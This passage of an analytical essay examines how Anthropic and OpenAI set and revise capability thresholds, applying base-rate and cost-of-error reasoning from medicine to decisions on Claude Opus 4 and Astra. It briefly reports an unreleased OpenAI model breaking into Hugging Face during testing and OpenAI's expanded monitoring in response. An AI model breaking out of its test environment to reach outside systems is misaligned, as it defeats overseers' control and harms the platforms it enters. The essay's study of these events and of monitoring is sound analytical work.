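| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research | Clarity about which abilities need stronger safeguards |
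| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes some insiders from the list of thieves that security must stop | Theft by insiders matters little to the dangers at this level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates the company's plans from its advice to the industry, and drops cyberattacks as a category | Competitors may not take the same precautions |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold | Readers pointed out an ambiguity |
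| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives an oversight body more say over outside reviews | – |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | A better match with the scenario |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold | Discussion raised a case the wording had not settled |

Anthropic did not attribute any of these changes to a harm that an AI model had caused. It came closest to learning from results in October 2024, after a year of testing. The first version, which was quite mechanical, named its tests in advance, required testing every three months, and called for a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning well before a sixfold increase in scale could make it dangerous. Anthropic found that the three-month schedule rushed its staff, that the best tests changed too quickly for its board to approve them in advance, and that nobody knew how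 to estimate the buffer reliably. It replaced the tests with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model is far enough from each threshold.

The company made this change partly because frequent testing took time away from better testing. It also had a good technical reason, since a fixed test that models soon outgrow is a poor cue. But the change reduced consistency, because two teams can disagree more easily about whether a case is convincing than about whether a model passed a named test. Kuncel and colleagues could recommend fixed formulas for hiring managers because the job had changed little in decades, while AI research is far less stable.

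Competition drove the largest revision. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. In version 3.0 of its policy, the company argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This is a reason to loosen the safeguards a threshold triggers, but it doesn't help decide where the threshold should be.

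Anthropic's policy also doesn't explain why it dropped cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed as a category to watch, without a full threshold. Anthropic says that other policies cover risks outside this one, but readers can no longer look up what level of hacking ability would alarm the company. Six months later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first model it had placed at that level in any category.

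The AI research threshold has changed the most. Anthropic added it in October 2024, and by July 2026 it was in its fifth wording. In February 2026 the threshold was progress that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' output, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling progress itself.

Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate this year because good ideas were running out, but AI doubled it back to normal, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without speeding up. It wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

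The timing deserves some suspicion. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like". Ambiguities usually surface when a model gets close to a threshold, so some rewriting at that point is natural, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from a lenient reading. Anthropic partly offset this incentive by promising to publish sabotage risk reports on its strongest models even if they had not crossed the threshold.

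### OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's first framework dates from December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The company revised it in April 2025, mainly for practical reasons. It removed the levels "low" and "medium" because they had no role in its decisions. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It dropped persuasion because that category did not meet the new criteria for severe harm.

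In August 2026 OpenAI had a different kind of reason to change its framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios called the result a rewrite of the framework in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI more mildly promised to "evolve" it in its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

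The breach is the clearest case on record of a harmful event changing one of these policies. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest, which did not involve the model that broke out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the company had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models of a certain strength use tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

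One incident can reveal that a rule omits something, but it is not enough evidence for moving a threshold, because that requires knowing how often models with a given test score would do the same. The changes OpenAI announced concerned monitoring, security and training, and did not alter the wording of the High and Critical thresholds.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, but let others continue under the new controls. It had promised to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether its August list of controls counts as a specification. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards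 safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to put its new practices into writing.

### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a kind of threshold that is much easier to measure. It is based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) before the later stages of training that turn it into a useful assistant. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) lists the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own data, along with the abilities that had appeared at each level. The table's second column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

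| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in hacking and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

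Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He has not proposed a number for the first limit.

Such a limit would come closest to a fitted rule of all the thresholds in this section, since someone has compared a score with what later happened. But the comparison was with later abilities, not harms, in a handful of models at one company. The expected danger also lies beyond the range of the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

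A second problem is that losses are hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one in four. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, so its loss per token is 0.69, though its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. Each company also measures its loss on its own private code, which is harder to adjust for. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, raised this objection on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

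The most damaging objection is that perplexity does not capture gains made after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies, but if it held for them, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the pace of progress. Kaplan warned that companies would respond to a cap by relying more on training by reward, which may be more dangerous.

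Test results and worry about competition prompted this proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help rivals, but judged the need for shared safety measures urgent enough to publish the figures anyway. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week later, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI was asking everyone to accept a common commitment, whereas Anthropic had responded to the same competitive pressure nine months earlier by loosening its own.

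### Thresholds written into law

Companies can revise their policies quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting an oversight body. The company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

Legal thresholds are harder to change, and companies keep them separate from their own thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. This document depends on the amounts of training compute specified in law, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

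The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations comes closest to being a frozen threshold. A company cannot reinterpret it when a new model comes close, and changing it takes a formal legal act. But the level of danger it corresponds to changes as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model trained two years from now with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations would fall below the threshold, yet be about as capable as one trained today with nine times as many operations.

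## Where to place the line when the harm is rare

The EU's lawmakers could have set their line at 10²⁴ operations or at 10²⁶. Whoever chooses a cut-off has to predict how likely harm is at each point on the scale and judge which mistakes would be worse. Formulas have a good record at prediction, but they can't determine how many needless safeguards are worth one prevented disaster. Prediction is also harder when harms are rare, because there are few cases to learn from.

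### Base rates and cutting scores

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test should, at a minimum, lead to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Wittman's psychiatrists barely met this standard, with 45% correct against a base rate of 41%. Meehl and Rosen could seldom tell whether published tests met it, because researchers almost never reported base rates.

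According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that psychologists confused the chance that a person with a disorder shows a certain sign with the chance that a person with the sign has the disorder. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a similar criticism of current medical research, much of which rates tests by how often they detect illness in people already known to be ill. A doctor instead knows the test result and wants to know the chance of illness.

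When dangerous models are rare, most of the models that an accurate evaluation flags can be safe. Suppose companies build 200 models and 2 of them are dangerous, meaning they would lead to serious harm if released without strong safeguards. An evaluation gives the right answer 90% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 19.8 of the 198 safe ones, 21.6 in all. Only 8.3% of the flagged models are dangerous. The evaluation classifies 180 of the 200 models correctly, while calling every model safe would classify 198 correctly.

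This hypothetical evaluation is nine times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one. The same ratio is between 6 and 10 for algorithms that predict suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* shows how much the usefulness of these algorithms depends on the base rate.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flagged people who have the outcome |
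|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.06–0.10% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 11–17% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53–66% |

Although researchers can fit these algorithms to outcomes, the great majority of alarms in the first two groups are still false. An AI company with a fitted rule would have the same problem.

### What a missed danger costs

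If 2 of 200 models are dangerous, someone who called all 200 safe would be right 99% of the time but would release both dangerous ones. Almost nobody thinks a needless safeguard is as bad as a disaster, but measuring accuracy gives the two errors equal weight.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use breast cancer to explain how the consequences of errors should affect a cut-off. If radiologists act on a 2% chance of cancer instead of waiting for 5%, they might catch 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. In a clinic where 5% of women have cancer, that means 38 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Nothing in the scans can show whether finding that cancer is worth the false alarms. Swets and colleagues also observed that researchers had often shown that formulas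 improve accuracy, but had seldom evaluated ways of choosing the cut-off. The evidence for actuarial rules is therefore mostly about how accurately they predict.

The basic rule for choosing a cut-off is short. Let p be the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adding safeguards costs (1 − p)F on average, because they are wasted if the model is safe. Leaving them off costs pM. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

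p > F/(F + M)

The line depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the line is 1/101, or about 1%. Each flagged model in the example has an 8.3% chance of being dangerous, so the company should safeguard all of them. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the line is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the company should not safeguard them.

The table gives the total cost of three policies for the 200 models, counting one false alarm as 1.

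| Cost of a miss | Safeguard no models | Safeguard flagged models | Safeguard every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 21.8 | 198 |
| 100 | 200 | 39.8 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 219.8 | 198 |

The evaluation is useful only if a miss is between 11 and about 890 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, even a model that passes is too risky to release without safeguards, since it still has a 0.11% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic would be thousands of times worse than a delayed or restricted product should want safeguards on every model, or a much better evaluation.

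Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. B may be much smaller than the damage the disease does, because treatment may prevent only part of it. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as a false alarm. If safeguards would prevent only half of that damage, B/H is 50 rather than 100, and the line rises from about 1% to about 2%.

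Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the costs. An AI company could easily make a similar mistake. If "dangerous" means a model could help a weapon maker, the cost of a miss should allow for the chance that no weapon maker uses the model. If "dangerous" means the model would lead to an attack, p already includes that chance, and reducing the cost of a miss to allow for it again would set the line too high.

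A cut-off implies a judgement about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* points out that a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower, must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, the parole board that refused anyone with at least a 40% chance of returning to prison treated a mistaken release as one and a half times as bad as a mistaken refusal. A 50% cut-off would have treated the two mistakes as equally bad.

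Some developers of fitted rules let the user decide where to place the line. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* describes a tool that estimates a patient's risk of suicide over the next year. With a cut-off of 1%, which implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool correctly classed 12,143 of 16,387 people as low-risk. But it also classed 62 of the 139 people who died by suicide as low-risk, and only about 2% of the high-risk group died by suicide. Its developers chose to report each patient's probability without a cut-off, partly because a "high risk" label can lead to an unnecessary hospital admission. An AI company can publish probabilities too, but it still has to decide whether to release the model with or without the safeguards.

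### What 50 quiet releases can show

The value of p in the cost rule depends on the base rate, and the figure of 2 dangerous models in 200 was invented. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a flagged model would have only a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and even a company that thought a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should not add the safeguards. If the rate were 1 in 10, the chance would be 50%, and a company that thought a miss only 10 times as bad should add them.

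Companies could try to learn the base rate by releasing models and counting disasters. Suppose they release 50 models and none leads to a disaster. If each release carried a 5.8% risk, there would still be a 5% chance of no disasters (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard this record cannot rule out a risk of nearly 6% per release. When no disasters have occurred, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of releases.

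The worse the harm, the longer the clean record has to be. A company needs 32 releases without harm to show that the risk is below 9.1%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the line is about 0.1% and the company would need roughly 3,000.

These figures also assume that the releases are alike. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a clean record for older models is weak evidence about the next one. If companies put safeguards on the riskiest of the 50, the record doesn't show how dangerous those models would have been without them. Employers have a similar problem when they see only the performance of the people they hired. Some attacks might also take years to prepare, so the record may not yet include harm from recent releases.

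Even one disaster in 50 releases would not show whether the true rate is above or below either the 1% line or the 9.1% line. It suggests a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, which includes both lines.

### Starting from a tolerable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which abilities would push risk above that level. Other industries already set such limits. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. Confirming that figure directly would take about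 three billion flight-hours without such a failure, so engineers have to calculate the risk from what they know about how aircraft fail.

An invented example shows how a company could derive a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack because of AI. Experts believe that ten groups a year try to carry one out, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack without AI is then about 1 in 10,000, so a model that doubled each group's chance would use up the whole allowance. The company would set its threshold at a doubling and design a study to detect one. But nobody knows the number of groups well, and if 100 were trying instead of ten, a model that raised each group's chance by only 10% would use up the allowance.

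For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them, and they want companies to keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. They argue that an explicit risk limit would make it harder for a company to finish a model and then decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. They say a limit would also help companies spend their safety budgets consistently and replace safeguards that turn out to be unsuitable. However, AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, and a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

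Whoever sets a risk threshold still has to weigh a model's harms against its benefits, decide how much to spend on reducing the harms, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in standard risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk when it plans the work, before it analyses any particular risk.

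Experts have not agreed on how to place the line for AI. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society about thresholds in late 2024. Most agreed that each threshold needs a justification, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. But respondents reached no consensus on what would justify a particular threshold, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below one.

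### A calculation for cyberattacks

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' differently worded thresholds on a common scale of expected harm. For each kind of attack they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it.

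For cyberattacks, they start from another team's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware against large firms, for example, accounts for $100 billion, from 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts a year, 60% of them successful, for another $12 billion. Across all ten kinds, the added cost is $67.9 billion a year.

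The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 tries. Most of the other inputs are guesses, which the researchers label as such, and they chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. When they estimate the same success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%. The $12 billion also leaves out help to attackers who were already active. If the model raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

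The researchers also estimate how the harm depends on who can use the model.

| Access to the model | Added harm per year, $500 billion baseline | Added harm per year, $100 billion baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion |
| Public access through the company | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
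| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, which they take from California's Senate Bill 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident. The figure for public access exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest baseline. To get below that amount, attackers' use of the model would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers are confident only about public access, and regard the figure for vetted customers as a target for auditors to check.

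The result for public access is less informative than it looks, because a much weaker model would also have exceeded $1 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crime. Under the same assumptions about those crimes, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. A company therefore can't use the calculation to identify the level of hacking ability at which it should start to worry.

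The estimate also covers only one side of the cost rule. The researchers set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although a model that finds security flaws can also help people fix them. Even if defenders cancelled 75% of the harm from common crime, $30.7 billion would remain, so this omission alone doesn't change the result for public access. But nobody has estimated the cost of a false alarm, which is what the public would lose if the company restricted the model.

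### A trigger that needs only one success

Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards for any model whose rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, a threshold that isn't based on the dollar figures. The attack has 32 steps and takes place on a copy of a company's network. Testers would set the number of tries in advance and give each model the same computing budget. No model completed the attack before 2026, so the researchers regard the first completion as a real change in ability.

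To keep the result from depending on one lucky try, the rule uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for finding the range of success rates that fit an observed count. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. The rule applies if the lower end is above zero.

With one success in ten tries, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.0025. This is above zero, so a single lucky try is enough. One success in 1,000 tries would also be enough, because the lower end is zero only when there are no successes. The statistical test therefore adds nothing to the simpler rule of requiring at least one success.

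| Successes in 10 tries | Lower end of the interval | Above zero? | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% | Yes | No |
| 2 (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 (Mythos Preview) | 26% | Yes | Yes |

The number of tries therefore strongly affects the result. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of crossing this threshold in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100, so a company that preferred not to cross it would want to register as few tries as possible. Zero successes in ten tries is also not very reassuring, since a model that succeeds 25% of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

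Requiring the lower end to exceed some positive figure, such as 5%, would fix the problem. The researchers considered a minimum success rate like this but preferred a plain yes-or-no boundary, because someone would have to defend the number chosen. That is a fair point, but the number determines how much luck the rule tolerates, and the cost rule offers a way to justify it. A minimum of 5% would have exempted GPT-5.5, which OpenAI placed at its High level for cyberattacks.

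### Thresholds for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all implicitly accepted, and settle on AI progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. They do not estimate expected harm because they consider automated AI research too unprecedented for a risk model.

Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the usual rate for a year, which produces one extra year of progress. Five times the usual rate for three months also produces one extra year, since 15 months of progress happen in three. Google's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either.

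One test of the rule uses Mythos Preview and an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, a gain of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of the rule's threshold of five. The rule always uses that earlier period as its baseline, because a rising baseline could hide a steady acceleration.

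This threshold is much easier to check than the companies' own, since an outsider needs only scores and dates. But it measures the speed of progress without showing that AI caused it, and it can detect an acceleration only after it has happened. The threshold is also set where the companies' existing wording overlaps, so it repeats any mistakes in that wording.

### Why biology has no number yet

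The researchers use the same formula for biological attacks but give no values for the number of attempts or the harm. If a cyber estimate is badly wrong, reports of breaches will eventually show it. Successful sophisticated biological attacks are practically unknown in modern times, so nobody can correct an estimate of them this way. The researchers conclude that the evidence is "too thin to support a quantitative floor".

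They do describe what a threshold would look like if experts supplied the missing estimates. It would apply when a simulation based on those estimates showed that AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by a set factor, such as two, in the 90th-percentile scenario. The improvement would also have to come at the stages that stop most attackers today, such as obtaining the materials, stabilizing them for use, and spreading them. Better advice on choosing a pathogen would not count, because current models already score near the maximum on tests of it.

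A multiple is an odd choice for a method that starts from expected harm, because the cost rule depends on the actual probability. Doubling a chance of 1 in 10 million is much less serious than doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* criticizes medical researchers' preference for relative over absolute risk on the same grounds. One practical advantage of a multiple is that a company can estimate it from an experiment without knowing how many people are planning attacks.

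### How examiners set pass marks

Without outcome data, a company would have to ask a panel of experts where to draw the line. Examiners have done this for decades, often with the Angoff method. Each panel member imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates, averaged across the panel. If a panel's average estimates for a three-question test are 90%, 60% and 45%, the pass mark is 1.95 out of 3, or 65%. A second panel with averages of 80%, 50% and 35% would set it at 55%. On a longer test with the same two pass marks, some candidates could pass under one panel and fail under the other.

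Biologists could do the same for an AI threshold by imagining a model that is only just able to give a novice dangerous help, and estimating how likely it would be to pass each test. This would break the vague question of how much help is "significant" into many smaller ones and produce a score that anyone could check a model against. A company could also have two separate panels rate the same tests, which would cost little and would show how much the line depended on who was on the panel.

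Close agreement between the panels would be less reassuring than it would be for an exam. Examiners have taught and marked many borderline candidates, and a licensing body can check how well the people who passed do the job. No biologist has ever seen a model that only just made an attack possible, so two panels could easily share a misconception.

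## How a model is judged to have crossed a threshold

After a company sets a threshold, someone has to decide whether each new model has crossed it. If staff weigh the evidence afresh for each model, the company loses most of the consistency that gives a written rule its advantage over expert judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about some of their decisions to show how much judgment went into them.

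### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft, and kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. Anthropic considered whether each model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, especially a biological one.

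Under Anthropic's policy at the time, staff had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. This meant explaining which threats they had considered, running tests, trying hard to draw out the model's full ability, and informally forecasting how much it might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not show this, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

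In one test, an uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would mean significant extra risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times.

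A strict cutoff of 2.8 would have passed the model, which had an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3, which was sensible because the trial was noisy. The groups were small, and Anthropic gives each average a margin of 11 to 13 points. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced an uplift of 2.9.

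No result could have reached the upper line. The internet group scored 25%, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only fourfold. Anthropic's alternative upper line was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also unreachable, because the difference could not exceed 0.75.

The table shows the main tests for the ASL-3 decision.

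| Test | Line set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
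| Evading DNA suppliers' screening | One design that both works and goes undetected | None | None |
| Laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Close to human level |
| Probing by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | None | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to matter |

Opus 4 crossed two of the seven numerical thresholds and Sonnet 4 crossed one. If Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to any model that crossed at least one threshold, it would have included both, along with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also beaten the experts on the image questions. A rule requiring a model to cross most of the thresholds would have included neither. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but no formula for combining the results, so its staff combined them by judgment.

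Anthropic also decided which test cutoffs still counted. It called the image test "saturated", meaning that models now score too well for the test to distinguish between them. It said the same of a programming task used to check for skill at AI research, where the cutoff was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, and Anthropic stopped treating the task as a valid way to rule out danger. It makes sense to retire a test that every model passes, but a reader of the policy could not have known beforehand which cutoffs would still count once a model crossed them.

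Anthropic also had to use judgment to show that Opus 4 was well below the next level up, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. Part of the evidence came from creative biology questions with no pass mark. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on these and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a big jump. Opus 4 scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question was counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That is a good argument, but a more cautious assessor might have worried about an attacker who could check the answers.

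Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 may not have depended on test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, even if it had not yet established the need. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic still had not determined whether the model required ASL-3, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that it didn't.

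### Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, automated test scores inform a decision that also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions internal evaluations and expert assessments but gives no scores. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold.

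Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI staff worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and found two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

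OpenAI still had to decide whether these results covered "many" critical systems, as its threshold requires. Its published examples are two products, a browser and an operating system, though a great many machines may run them. OpenAI also didn't publish a score that would have made Astra Critical or one that would have ruled that out. Another team could have classified Astra as an exceptionally strong High model based on the same results.

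Both companies chose caution when they were in doubt, which counts against the suspicion that developers will always read a vague threshold in their own favour. But both still released their models, Anthropic launching Opus 4 together with the new protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, judged its own safeguards sufficient, and released the model on 3 September.

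### Asking the staff

For AI research, Anthropic has relied on expert judgment more directly, by asking its employees. Its threshold in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Every researcher surveyed about Opus 4 agreed that the model fell short, and most of the test scores supported that conclusion.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated evaluations for AI research, according to the system card quoted in *Special edition* (lifearchitect, 2026). Those tests could no longer help, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

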